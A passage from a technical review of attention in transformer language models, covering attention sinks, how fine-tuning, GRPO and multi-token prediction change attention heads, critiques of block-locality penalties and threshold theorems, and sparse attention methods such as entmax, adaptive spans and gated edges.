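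Rizwan and colleagues mention a third interpretation, in which the model stores information in a sink and retrieves it later. Under a causal mask, the first token can't receive information from any other token, so it can't store anything about the text that follows. This interpretation could therefore apply only to sinks later in the text, such as those on punctuation, or to models with bidirectional attention.

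Gated models provide the most direct test of whether long texts require sinks. Qiu and colleagues extended a gated and an ungated model to contexts of 32,000 tokens and tested both on RULER, a benchmark for long texts, where the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5. They then stretched the context to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the position encoding without further training. The gated model's score fell to 58.8 and the ungated model's to 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ungated model's sinks don't adapt to the adjusted encoding, but they have no theory to explain why.

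## Do fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and multi-token prediction change attention?

Developers usually train a language model further after pre-training, to make it follow instructions or reason through problems. This later training normally keeps the causal mask and the architecture, so studying its effects avoids the main confounder in comparisons between next-token and masked-token models. Little is known about how it changes attention, because most studies measure accuracy or the importance of individual heads, and few compare attention weights before and after. One that did, the comparison of sink rates in base and chat models, found little change. Retraining by diffusion is an exception because it also changes the mask.

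### How the training signal changes

Supervised fine-tuning keeps next-token prediction but applies it to selected examples, each a prompt with a good answer. Usually only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. In distillation, a larger model writes the answers. The gradient of an attention score has the same form as in pre-training, so any change in attention comes from the new texts and from which positions count toward the loss.

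Reinforcement learning doesn't need a model answer. The language model writes several answers to a problem, and a program rewards each one, for example with 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, turns these rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the problem provides no training signal. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a stock phrase.

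Apart from the limits GRPO places on each update, and a constant for the length of the answer, the loss for a token is its cross-entropy multiplied by the advantage. The change in an attention score then becomes

change in sⱼ = η A aⱼ (uⱼ − ū)

When an answer is right, reinforcement learning moves attention towards the tokens that most raised the probability of the words the model wrote, as fine-tuning does. When an answer is wrong, the advantage A is negative, so attention moves away from those tokens. Many of these changes are small because the model wrote the answers itself and had already given most of their tokens a high probability.

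### BERT before and after fine-tuning

Early work compared BERT with versions fine-tuned to classify pairs of sentences. The classifier reads only the final vector of the classification marker, so in the last layer only the marker's attention affects the loss. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a visualisation tool that traces attention back from the marker in that layer. It finds the tokens the marker attends to strongly, then the tokens those attend to one layer down, and so on through all 12 layers.

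In a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, the fine-tuned model's attention often involved question words such as "who" and "what". In one example, "what" attended to the answer, "jacksonvillians or jaxons", after fine-tuning but not before. When two sentences were not paraphrases, attention centred on the phrases that differed between them. These changes are plausible for the tasks, but DeRose and colleagues support them with selected cases and user feedback, and don't establish whether attention became more concentrated or more distant overall.

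### New heads in reasoning models

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared individual attention heads across reasoning models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, with supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They also examined a version of the same model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model.

To find the heads that matter, they ran each model on two versions of a prompt, one followed by the opening of its own kind of answer and the other by an opening typical of the other model. They then scored every connection between components:

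score = change in the sending component's output × average gradient at the receiving component

The gradient measures how strongly the model's prediction responds, averaged over steps between the two prompts. Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, simplified the resulting circuit, and called a head emergent if it appeared after training but not before. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model's circuit contained 56 heads. The emergent heads were:

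| Training | Emergent heads | Typical location |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from R1 | 32 | early to middle layers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34 | middle to late layers |
| GRPO, competition-style problems | 19 | spread across layers |
| GRPO, school problems | 20 | spread across layers |

During fine-tuning, about half of the new heads appeared within 100 steps, and most stayed. Under GRPO, heads joined and left the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning steadily adds heads, while GRPO searches for a small, effective set. Learning rates could explain part of this difference more simply. The main fine-tuning run used a rate 40 times that of the main GRPO run, and larger updates could add more heads to the circuit whatever the objective. The pattern also varied between models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the new fine-tuning heads were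 in early to middle layers, and GRPO activated many more heads after step 500.

The method can also find different heads when the model's weights have not changed. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a written reasoning phase, depending on its prompt, and its circuit contained many more heads with reasoning switched off. Some of the heads that emerged in the training experiments may therefore reflect the new style of answer, since reasoning models begin with phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem".

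### What removing the heads does

Park and colleagues tested the heads by zeroing the output of about five to ten of them. The table gives the percentage of problems the distilled models solved. AMC is another mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
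| 1.5B | emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | original model's | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | original model's | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

The paper's claim that ablation consistently degrades performance holds only for the smaller model. In that model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score, but removing heads found only in the original model's circuit lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the larger model's rise from 40.0 to 53.3 is four problems and the smaller model's fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is one.

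Other interventions are equally hard to interpret. Removing the heads that emerged in fine-tuning brought scores close to zero, but the baseline scores in the results table are the original model's. If Park and colleagues removed the heads from that model, it already depended on them before fine-tuning. They also scaled a set of GRPO heads in the original model. Strengthening these heads by 30% raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 56.0% to 60.2%, but halving their strength raised it to 63.0%. Each change lowered the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%.

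Setting a head's output to zero is a severe intervention because it also removes what the head contributes regardless of the text. In a pilot test, Park and colleagues instead replaced the outputs with their averages. Removing five emergent heads this way had nearly the same effect as removing five original heads, lowering the AMC score from about 60 to about 50. They chose zeroing partly because averaging separated the two groups poorly, but that result is evidence against a special role for the emergent heads.

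None of these tests shows a change in attention weights. A head can become important because later layers use its output differently, even if it attends to the same tokens as before. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Prakash and colleagues that fine-tuning a model to keep track of objects mainly strengthened existing mechanisms.

### Attention weights before and after reinforcement learning

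*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* tracked attention entropy while models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Low-entropy and high-entropy tokens stayed clearly separated throughout training, in both raw and normalised entropy, so training didn't make attention uniform across tokens. However, the study chose the two groups by their entropy, which built in some of the separation, and both groups could have shifted while the gap between them remained.

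More direct comparisons come from models that process images as well as text, though their results seem to disagree. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) measured the average attention weight from the words of a model's reasoning to the image. After reinforcement learning, this weight rose in the middle and later layers under several training recipes but hardly changed in the early layers. If training shortened the answers, that alone would raise the average, but probably in the early layers too.

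*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compared a fine-tuned model with its reinforcement-learning version on the same ten recorded sessions, so differences in what the models write could not affect the result. Their attention maps over the image had a median correlation of 0.98. However, correlation ignores the overall level of attention. If one model gave every part of the image twice as much weight as the other, the correlation would still be 1. Reinforcement learning could therefore increase total attention to an image while barely changing how that attention is distributed over it. Both results concern images, so they may not carry over to attention between words.

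### Local and global heads

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, used attention to decide which parts of an answer reinforcement learning should emphasise. They first measured Qwen3-4B-Base, before any reinforcement learning, on school mathematics problems. For each head, they averaged the attention distance over all tokens of the answer. They called the 30% of heads with the shortest average distances local and the 30% with the longest global. These labels are relative, so every model has both local and global heads, even if training has made all its heads more local. Because the average includes attention to the first token, a head that attends strongly to that token (an attention sink) can count as global.

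For the local heads, Li and colleagues took the average weight āₜₛ from token t to token s and calculated how far back each token reaches, counting any distance above 10 as 10:

windowed distance = Σₛ āₜₛ min(t − s, 10)

A token that gives half its attention to the previous token and half to one 40 positions back scores 5.5, compared with 20.5 without the limit. The windowed distance tended to rise at the start of a phrase and fall within it. The model's next-token predictions were also less certain where this distance peaked, with an average entropy of 0.36 compared with 0.24 overall.

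For the global heads, Li and colleagues measured how much attention each token receives from later ones. Peaks in this measure coincided with or came just after a peak in windowed distance in 53% of cases, compared with 37% expected by chance. They interpret this as a rhythm in which the model looks back to plan a step, then writes a token that anchors the reasoning that follows.

Li and colleagues tested the anchors by forcing the model to write a different word at a chosen position. The rest of the answer shared 53% of its vocabulary with the original when the change was at a strongly attended token, and 63% when it was at a weakly attended one. They treat this as causal evidence, but they changed the word rather than the attention. Replacing "much" with "long" in "how much does he spend" changes the question being answered, regardless of which heads attend to that word.

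### Using attention to assign credit

In the training experiment, Li and colleagues multiplied the advantage by 1.5 for selected tokens. They chose tokens where the windowed distance changed sharply, tokens that received much attention from later ones, or a combination of both. The results give accuracy on arithmetic puzzles, the average of five mathematics tests for an 8-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on logic puzzles:

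| Tokens with extra weight | Arithmetic puzzles | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 52.6 | 39.4 | 83.9 |
| Random | 55.0 | 39.6 | 89.3 |
| Uncertain predictions | 57.7 | 40.1 | 90.3 |
| Local signal | 59.9 | 41.3 | 91.4 |
| Global signal | 60.4 | 42.1 | 93.2 |
| Both signals | 63.1 | 43.2 | 93.5 |

The attention signals gave the best results in all three columns, although random selection produced more than half of the improvement on the logic puzzles. Separating the heads also mattered. In the 4-billion-parameter model, combining the signals raised the average mathematics score from 37.1 to 39.2, but when Li and colleagues averaged attention over all heads instead, the score fell to 36.5, below ordinary GRPO.

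They describe the method as reasonably robust to its settings, but much of the gain disappears when the settings change. Changing the distance limit from 10 to 5 or 20 lowered the local signal's score to 37.2 and 37.0 respectively, about the same as ordinary GRPO. In the 8-billion-parameter model, giving extra weight to the top 40% of tokens scored 43.2, compared with 40.6 for the top 20% and 40.2 for the top 60%.

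The experiment supports using attention to find important tokens. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning makes attention more local or more global, because the scores measure accuracy. The loss doesn't directly reward any attention pattern, since the training procedure treats the extra weights as fixed numbers when calculating gradients. Measuring every head's attention distance on the same texts before and after training would show how it changes.

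### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction changes what the model predicts at each position. According to Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, recent models that use it include DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Extra output modules predict K further tokens, and their losses join the ordinary one:

loss = next-token loss + λ × average loss on the K further tokens

The gradients also add up, so a token's usefulness to a query in the shared layers is its usefulness for predicting the next token plus λ times its average usefulness for predicting the further ones. Suppose a nearby token has a usefulness of 0.6 for the next token and 0 for later ones, while a distant token has 0.2 and 0.5. Next-token training favours the nearby token. With λ = 1, the distant token leads by 0.7 to 0.6, but with λ = 0.3 it reaches only 0.35. Multi-token prediction can therefore encourage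 longer-range attention if distant tokens help more with later tokens and the extra loss has enough weight. Nearby tokens may also be the best evidence for later ones, in which case attention would stay local. The extra modules may have their own attention layers, which could attend to distant tokens and leave the shared layers unchanged.

A path-finding task that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024 provides some evidence that next-token training can miss distant dependencies. According to the summary in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2025), next-token training encouraged a shortcut and left accuracy at the level of guessing, while a form of multi-token prediction reduced the problem. Also in 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues trained language models with a separate output head for each future token and reported better generation, mostly of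 code.

Gerontopoulos and colleagues replace the extra modules with register tokens, inserted between the ordinary tokens during training and removed afterwards. A register placed after token t predicts token t + d and has position number t + d − 1. With t = 10 and d = 4, the register has position 13 and predicts token 14, but the nearest ordinary token it can attend to is token 10, so it has to use information from at least three positions back. Ordinary tokens can't attend to registers, but both use the same query and key weights, so this training might also affect attention between ordinary tokens.

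Fine-tuning Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B with registers improved mathematical reasoning and summarisation more than ordinary fine-tuning did, even when the latter ran for about twice as long. These results are accuracy and text-overlap scores, so they don't measure the effect on attention.

Teoh's analysis gives a reason to doubt that the effect would be strong. If p is the extra module's prediction for a token, q the model's own next-token prediction once it has read the words in between, and x the correct answer, the error splits into two parts:

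p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3 in its early prediction and 0.6 in its later one, the early prediction's error is −0.7. The gap between the two predictions accounts for −0.3 of this, and the residual is the other −0.4. Teoh found that the residual is mostly noise and interferes more with learning as models grow. Removing it from the gradient that reaches the shared layers lowered next-token perplexity in models from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The remaining part trains the model to anticipate what it will predict a few words later, which could still reward attention to distant tokens. Perplexity doesn't measure this, but comparing attention distance in the shared layers with and without the residual could show whether it happens.

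## Can a penalty confine attention to blocks of text?

A developer can try to train for localised attention directly by dividing the text into blocks and adding a loss term that penalises attention between blocks. Joachim Diederich proposed this for what he calls localist language models, in which a "locality dial" is meant to set how strongly attention stays within a block. In his experiments so far, the penalty did little harm only where attention barely changed.

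### The penalty for one row of attention

Suppose a text has six tokens in two blocks, tokens 1 to 3 and tokens 4 to 6. The query is token 6, and its attention weights are 0.60, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10. Block fidelity is the share of attention that stays in the query's own block:

F = Σ aⱼ over all tokens j in the query's block

Here F is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.30. The simplest penalty on attention between blocks is λ(1 − F), which is 0.70 at λ = 1 and 0.35 at λ = 0.5.

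In the score gradient, this penalty adds λ to the usefulness of every token in the query's block. At λ = 1 and a learning rate of 1, it raises the score of token 5 by 0.15 × 0.70, or about 0.11, and lowers that of token 1 by 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. The prediction loss also changes the scores, so a distant token can keep its attention if it improves the prediction enough.

The penalty does not depend on how attention is spread inside the block, and attention to a sink counts the same as attention to any other distant token. If the model swapped the weights of tokens 1 and 4, fidelity would rise from 0.30 to 0.85 with no change in entropy. If token 1 was only absorbing spare attention and token 4 now did so instead, the head would still draw on much the same information. This matters for GPT-2, where many heads use the first token as a sink.

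With five-token blocks, the penalty also discourages some attention to the previous token while allowing some attention four positions back. A perfect previous-token head has a fidelity of only 0.8, because one query in five is the first token in its block and attends to the block before.

### What the theory penalises

The original theory uses a different penalty. Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs A Mathematical Framework for Dynamic Locality Control*, penalises groups of query and key weights:

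loss = prediction loss + Σ αᵢ (‖W_Q,ᵢ‖ + ‖W_K,ᵢ‖)

The sum runs over all heads and blocks, and αᵢ is the dial for block i. Another term, not shown here, penalises the value weights. Each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a group, so the penalty can push a whole group to exactly zero, much as a penalty on |w| can remove a single direction.

It's unclear how this penalty would confine attention to part of a text. Diederich (2025), in *First Experiments with Localist Language Models*, assigns the rows of the query matrix to text positions. But a transformer uses the same query weights at every position, and the rows correspond to coordinates of the token vector, of which there are 256 in the model he trained. Setting some rows to zero makes a head ignore those coordinates in every token, but the head can still attend to any position.

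Even if the penalty set all scores between blocks to zero, tokens would still attend across blocks, because softmax gives a score of zero a positive weight. Preventing this would require an attention mask.

A very strong penalty would have the opposite of the intended effect. The sum includes every block, so a stronger penalty also shrinks the weights a head needs to find the right tokens. If the penalty is strong enough, the loss is lowest when all query and key weights are zero. Every score is then equal, and attention is spread evenly across all available tokens.

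### The threshold theorem

The theorem avoids this outcome by assumption. It supposes that for each head, the best key in the correct block scores higher than the best key elsewhere by an average margin of at least δ. If τ is the temperature, the number that divides the scores before softmax, then a penalty at or above the following threshold is supposed to localise attention:

λ = (C′ / τ) · e^(−δ/τ)

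C′ collects constants that depend on the loss, the data and the block size. The proof's main argument is that the margin keeps attention on the wrong blocks small, so the weights that serve those blocks receive only a weak gradient, and a penalty stronger than that gradient drives those weights to zero.

The first step assumes what the theorem is meant to show. If the correct block outscores the others by a wide margin, softmax concentrates attention there without any penalty. The threshold falls as the margin grows because less of the concentration has to come from the penalty.

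Diederich suggests a penalty of at least 10, a margin of 2 and a temperature of 0.1 for "localist mode", and 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for "distributed mode". The localist margin and temperature alone give the best token in the correct block about 485 million times the weight of any token outside it, compared with 1.1 times in distributed mode. With the localist values, the threshold is about 0.00000002 × C′, so even the distributed penalty of 0.01 would exceed it unless C′ were very large.

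Two steps in the proof also need repair. First, a positive average margin doesn't guarantee a positive margin for every query. Margins of 5 and −1 average 2, but the second query still scores the wrong block higher. Second, many tokens with small individual weights can together take most of the attention. If δ/τ = 2 and one correct token competes with 63 others, each of the others can have 0.135 times the correct token's weight, and together they can take about 90% of the attention.

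Diederich's experimental paper corrects both problems. It requires the margin for every query and gives a lower bound on correctly placed attention that includes the number of tokens N:

correctly placed attention ≥ 1 − N · e^(−δ/τ)

With 64 tokens, this guarantees 94% at δ/τ = 7 but nothing at δ/τ = 2. The paper also assumes that changes in the prediction change the loss by a limited amount, that the token vectors have limited length and variance, and that different blocks are not too strongly correlated. Its threshold becomes

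λ = 2LRσ√n / (τ(1 − ρ)) · e^(−δ/τ)

where L, R and σ are the limits on the loss, vector length and spread, n is the block size and ρ the largest correlation between blocks. With L, R, σ and τ all equal to 1, five-token blocks and ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 1.21 for a margin of 2 and 0.06 for a margin of 5. The formula still asks for the least penalty where attention is already most localised.

### Three meanings of λ

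Neither the penalised quantity nor λ stays the same across Diederich's theory, his first experiments and his later work on GPT-2:

| | What the penalty acts on | Meaning of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | norms of query and key weight groups | threshold for the dial α |
| First experiments | the same norms | both the threshold and a dial from 0 to 1 that scales all penalties |
| GPT-2 study | attention to distant positions | penalty strength in one layer |

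We therefore can't infer the effect of λ = 0.6 in a GPT-2 layer from its effect in the first experiments. The theorem is about weight norms, so it doesn't cover the GPT-2 penalty either.

The penalty is part of the training loss, so changing it after training does not change the model's weights, although Diederich also describes the dial as adjustable at that stage. The first experiments used a separately trained model for each setting of the prediction test, and the GPT-2 study also needed a separate model for each schedule. A user can lower the temperature of a finished model, but this sharpens attention towards the highest-scoring token, whichever block it is in.

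### The first experiments

For the first test, Diederich trained a model with two layers, three heads per layer and about 23 million parameters on 2.1 million tokens from WikiText. The blocks were consecutive groups of five tokens. He measured attention on samples of 200 tokens and repeated the prediction runs from three random starting points. The third column converts entropy into an effective number of attended tokens:

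| λ | Entropy (bits) | Effective tokens | Perplexity | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.18 | 145 | 4.66 ± 0.12 | 84.1% |
| 0.4 | 7.17 | 144 | 4.67 ± 0.11 | 84.9% |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 141 | 4.65 ± 0.09 | 84.7% |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 129 | 9.81 ± 0.39 | 76.6% |
| 1.0 | 5.36 | 41 | 8.51 ± 0.24 | 79.4% |

Diederich concludes that λ = 0.6 is a "sweet spot" that beats the unpenalised model while making attention easier to interpret. But perplexity at λ = 0.6 is only 0.01 lower than without a penalty, about a tenth of the variation between runs, and λ = 0.4 has higher accuracy. Attention at λ = 0.6 still spreads over 141 tokens, compared with 145 without a penalty. The table shows that a penalty too weak to change attention much also does little harm.

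Only λ = 1 clearly concentrates attention, and it raises perplexity from 4.66 to 8.51. Even then, attention covers the equivalent of 41 tokens, while a query confined to a five-token block could cover at most five. The result at λ = 0.8 is worse still, although the paper describes it as between the extremes. The stopping rule may have contributed, because it allowed training to end early once validation perplexity fell below 10. These two models stopped after five and four epochs and may not have finished learning.

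The fidelity scores don't show how well attention stayed on its targets. They rise from 1.07 at λ = 0 to 5.40 at λ = 1, so they can't be shares of attention, which never exceed 1. Diederich explains that he weighted certain "anchor" tokens in each block and that these weights can add up to more than 1 across blocks. The weights depend on how much attention each anchor receives, so the score is partly circular, because it gives more weight to tokens the model already attends to.

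The entropies have a more serious problem. Under a causal mask, entropy averaged over all queries in a 200-token text can't exceed 6.23 bits, because early queries have few tokens in view. Yet six of the eleven settings in the full list have entropies between 7.15 and 7.18 bits. Such values are possible only if queries could attend to later tokens or the average left out many early queries. The paper mentions no causal mask. If the prediction runs also lacked one, the model could read the word it had to predict, which would explain how a two-layer model trained on so little text got 84% of next words exactly right. Elsewhere, the paper gives the text length as 64 tokens. At that length, entropy couldn't exceed 6 bits even without a mask.

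### Strengthening the penalty with depth

In his later study, Diederich fine-tuned GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and made the penalty stronger in later layers. His reasoning is that early layers need wide context to build up the meaning of each token, while late layers select the output and are therefore the ones worth making transparent. For layers numbered 0 to 11, the schedule is

λ(ℓ) = (ℓ / 11)^β

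A higher β postpones the penalty. The steepest schedule has β = 5:

| Layer | Uniform penalty | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum over all 12 layers | 12 | 6 | 2.4 |

In Diederich's approximation, a layer's capacity to carry information falls as (1 − λ)², so a layer keeps more than 95% of it only if λ is below about 0.025. With β = 5, that holds for layers 0 to 5, which is half of the model, but Diederich argues that steep schedules leave about 90% of layers above 95%.

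He also replaced the fixed blocks with adaptive ones, which he formed by semantic clustering, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The last column gives the increase in cross-entropy over the unpenalised model:

| Penalty | Perplexity | Relative to baseline | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Steepest schedule | 7.87 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Uniform | 9.27 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
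| Fixed five-token blocks | about 49.5 | 6.5 | 1.88 |

Diederich attributes the steepest schedule's good result to concentrating the penalty in late layers, but the smaller total penalty explains it just as well. Summed over layers, the steepest schedule applies 20% of the uniform penalty, and its extra loss is 19% of the uniform model's. Among his schedules, steeper ones always apply less penalty in total, so their better perplexity can't show that late layers tolerate the penalty better. A penalty of 0.2 in every layer would be a suitable control, as would the steepest schedule in reverse, with the strongest penalty in the first layer.

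The attention measurements leave it unclear whether the steepest schedule localised attention. Average entropy was 2.43 bits, against 2.42 without a penalty, so attention was no more concentrated. Block fidelity rose from 0.119 to 0.194, which still leaves about 80% of attention outside the query's block. If these figures average all 12 layers equally, the last two layers could have produced the whole rise by gaining 0.45 each. But in the study's sample sentence, fidelity was higher in the first layer, which has no penalty, than in the last, which has the full penalty. This is weak evidence, from a single sentence, against the late localisation that the schedule is supposed to produce.

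The factor of 6.5 also makes the comparison with fixed blocks look clearer than it is. In an earlier series of single runs, Diederich combined fixed five-token blocks with the steepest schedule and got a perplexity of 14.64, 1.89 times that series' baseline. Adaptive blocks still did better under the same schedule, at 1.04 times the baseline. But the difference between 1.89 and 6.5 must come from something other than the type of block, most likely a stronger penalty.

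With five seeds, the differences in perplexity are unlikely to be accidents of initialisation, but every run used the same training text, Diederich's own book *The Psychology of Artificial Superintelligence*. The model also began with attention patterns from ordinary pre-training, so the study can't show what a block penalty would do from the start of training. Diederich is the sole author of all this work and reports pending patents on the method. There appears to be no independent replication.

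### Hard local windows

Developers can also restrict attention through the architecture, with no penalty to tune. In *How Much Do Modifications to Transformer Language Models Affect Their Ability to Learn Linguistic Knowledge?*, Sun, Dillon and Iyyer (2022) trained 16-layer next-token models on 80 million tokens from Wikipedia. In one model, every head in every layer could attend only to the five most recent tokens. They tried windows of 2, 3, 5 and 10 tokens and chose 5 because it gave the lowest validation perplexity.

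The BLiMP benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The local model averaged 0.76 and the ordinary model 0.75. The local model did better on ellipsis (0.81 against 0.76) and slightly worse on agreement between subject and verb (0.84 against 0.86). Three other models, which kept full attention but were trained with modified losses, also averaged 0.75 or 0.76.

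A five-token window is much less restrictive than a fixed five-token block because it moves with the query. Over 16 layers, information in the window model can travel 64 positions or more. With strict blocks that have the same borders in every layer, information could never cross a border, however deep the model. This may partly explain why fixed five-token blocks harmed GPT-2's performance so much, although a penalty only discourages crossing. BLiMP's short sentences fit well within the window model's total reach, so Sun and colleagues' result doesn't show that models can use local attention on long documents without losing performance.

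A depth schedule avoids the isolation of strict blocks by leaving the early layers unpenalised. A token's vector may therefore already contain information from anywhere in the text before it reaches the penalised layers, so even perfect block fidelity in the last layer wouldn't mean that the prediction relied on that block alone. Researchers also continue to work on blocks built into the attention mechanism, as in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026). Another kind of penalty acts on individual attention edges and needs no blocks.

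## Can a penalty remove most attention connections without harming the model?

On short texts, a penalty on individual attention edges can remove almost all of them while next-token predictions stay nearly as good. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2 small until it used only 0.22% of its edges, and its cross-entropy rose from 3.48 to 3.50. The method doesn't need blocks or favour nearby tokens, but it does need attention weights of exactly zero, which ordinary softmax can't produce.

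### Attention with exact zeros

Softmax never fully removes an attention connection, because an exponential is never zero. Penalising the total size of the weights, the usual way to push numbers to zero, has no effect here because the weights for each query always add up to 1.

Martins and Astudillo proposed sparsemax as an alternative in 2016. It subtracts a threshold t from every score, sets negative results to zero, and adjusts t until the weights add up to 1. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, used a more general function called entmax:

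aⱼ = max((α − 1)sⱼ − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

At α = 2 this is sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 it becomes softmax. For three tokens with scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, the weights are:

| Function | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Sparsemax | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

Under sparsemax, a token gets all the attention once its score is at least 1 above every other score. At α = 1.5, the gap must be at least 2. These gaps stay the same however many tokens the query can attend to, unlike the gaps that softmax needs. A drawback of zero weights is that when a query gives a token zero weight, the token's score for that query gets no gradient, so training can't directly raise it again.

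Correia and colleagues let each head learn its own α between 1 and 2. They used the ordinary translation loss, with no penalty for open edges, and the models translated about as well as softmax models on four language pairs. The largest gain was from English to German, where BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 26.02 to 26.93. Most of the heads they tracked moved towards softmax at first, but after about a thousand steps some reversed direction and became sparse. In the encoder, which reads the whole source sentence, the heads split into a very sparse group and a fairly dense one. The decoder's heads did not split this way and tended towards denser attention. Correia and colleagues suggest that the causal mask already leaves the decoder few tokens to attend to, so dropping many more would harm it.

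Exact zeros made little difference to heads that were already concentrated. The encoder's previous-token heads gave the previous token a median weight of 93.5% with softmax and 95.9% with a learned α.

Also in 2019, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, penalised how far back a head could reach. Each head in their character-level language models learned a span z, and a mask multiplied the exponential of every score by

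m(x) = min(max((R + z − x) / R, 0), 1)

where x is the distance to the earlier character and R, set to 32, is the width of the mask's sloping edge. With z = 100, characters up to 100 positions back keep their full weight, a character 116 positions back keeps half, and everything from 132 positions back gets zero. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1, and the training loss includes a small penalty on the sum of all spans.

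With a limit of 8,192 characters, the average span in a 12-layer model was only 314. In a similar model with a limit of 4,096, the lowest five layers had the shortest spans possible, while a few heads in higher layers had spans of several thousand characters. All spans started at zero, so the penalty kept long-range attention from developing in the lower layers, where longer spans didn't help enough to outweigh it. A 24-layer model with an average span of 245 scored 1.07 bits per character on text from Wikipedia, about the same as the 1.08 of the earlier Transformer-XL, which had a span of 3,800.

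This penalty encourages nearby attention but not concentrated attention, since a head with a span of 4,000 characters can still spread its weight over all of them. It also works on pretrained models. *EdgeBERT* (2020) learned spans while fine-tuning ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, so that the hardware could skip any head whose span had shrunk to zero.

### A gate on every edge

Draye and colleagues took their method from a model of moving objects. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) trained a transformer to predict the next state of every object in a scene, with one token per object. Two billiard balls that are far apart don't affect each other, so the model should have no connection between them until they are about to collide. Lei and colleagues argued that a cut-off on ordinary attention weights can't reliably find the connections that matter. A softmax model can predict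 well as long as the relevant object gets some attention, even if irrelevant objects get more.

The method keeps softmax and adds a random on-off gate to every edge:

gate: Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), otherwise 0

output: oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

expected number of edges: Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

σ is the sigmoid function, and aᵢⱼ is the ordinary softmax weight. The penalty uses the expected number of edges because that number changes smoothly with the query and key weights, while a gate jumps between 0 and 1. Training uses a standard smooth approximation of the gates to calculate gradients.

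Suppose the products of a query with three keys are 3, 0 and −3. The gates open with probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, so the expected number of edges is 1.5. With 64-dimensional keys, softmax divides the products by 8, so its weights are a fairly even 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. A gate can therefore be almost certain to close while softmax still gives the token a substantial weight.

The gate acts after softmax, and the model does not rescale the remaining weights. If only the first gate opens, the head passes on 0.46 of the first token's value, and if none opens, it passes on nothing. The model can keep all three gates almost always closed without changing its softmax weights. Softmax depends only on the differences between the products, so subtracting 10 from all three leaves the weights at 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. But even the most likely gate then opens less than once in a thousand times.

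The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so developers can load its trained weights unchanged. The random gates disturb the model at first, but Draye and colleagues found that it recovered within a small number of steps. They rejected the simpler option of keeping a fixed number of the highest attention weights for each query, because the right number is hard to choose and heads may need different numbers in different contexts.

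### A limit on the prediction loss

Lei and colleagues found that a fixed penalty was difficult to tune, since a strong one produced models with no connections. They turned the problem around and set a limit on the prediction loss instead. Draye and colleagues do the same for language models:

minimise the expected number of edges, subject to cross-entropy ≤ τ

The target τ is slightly higher than the original model's loss. During training, the two parts form a single expression:

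expected number of edges + λ (cross-entropy − τ)

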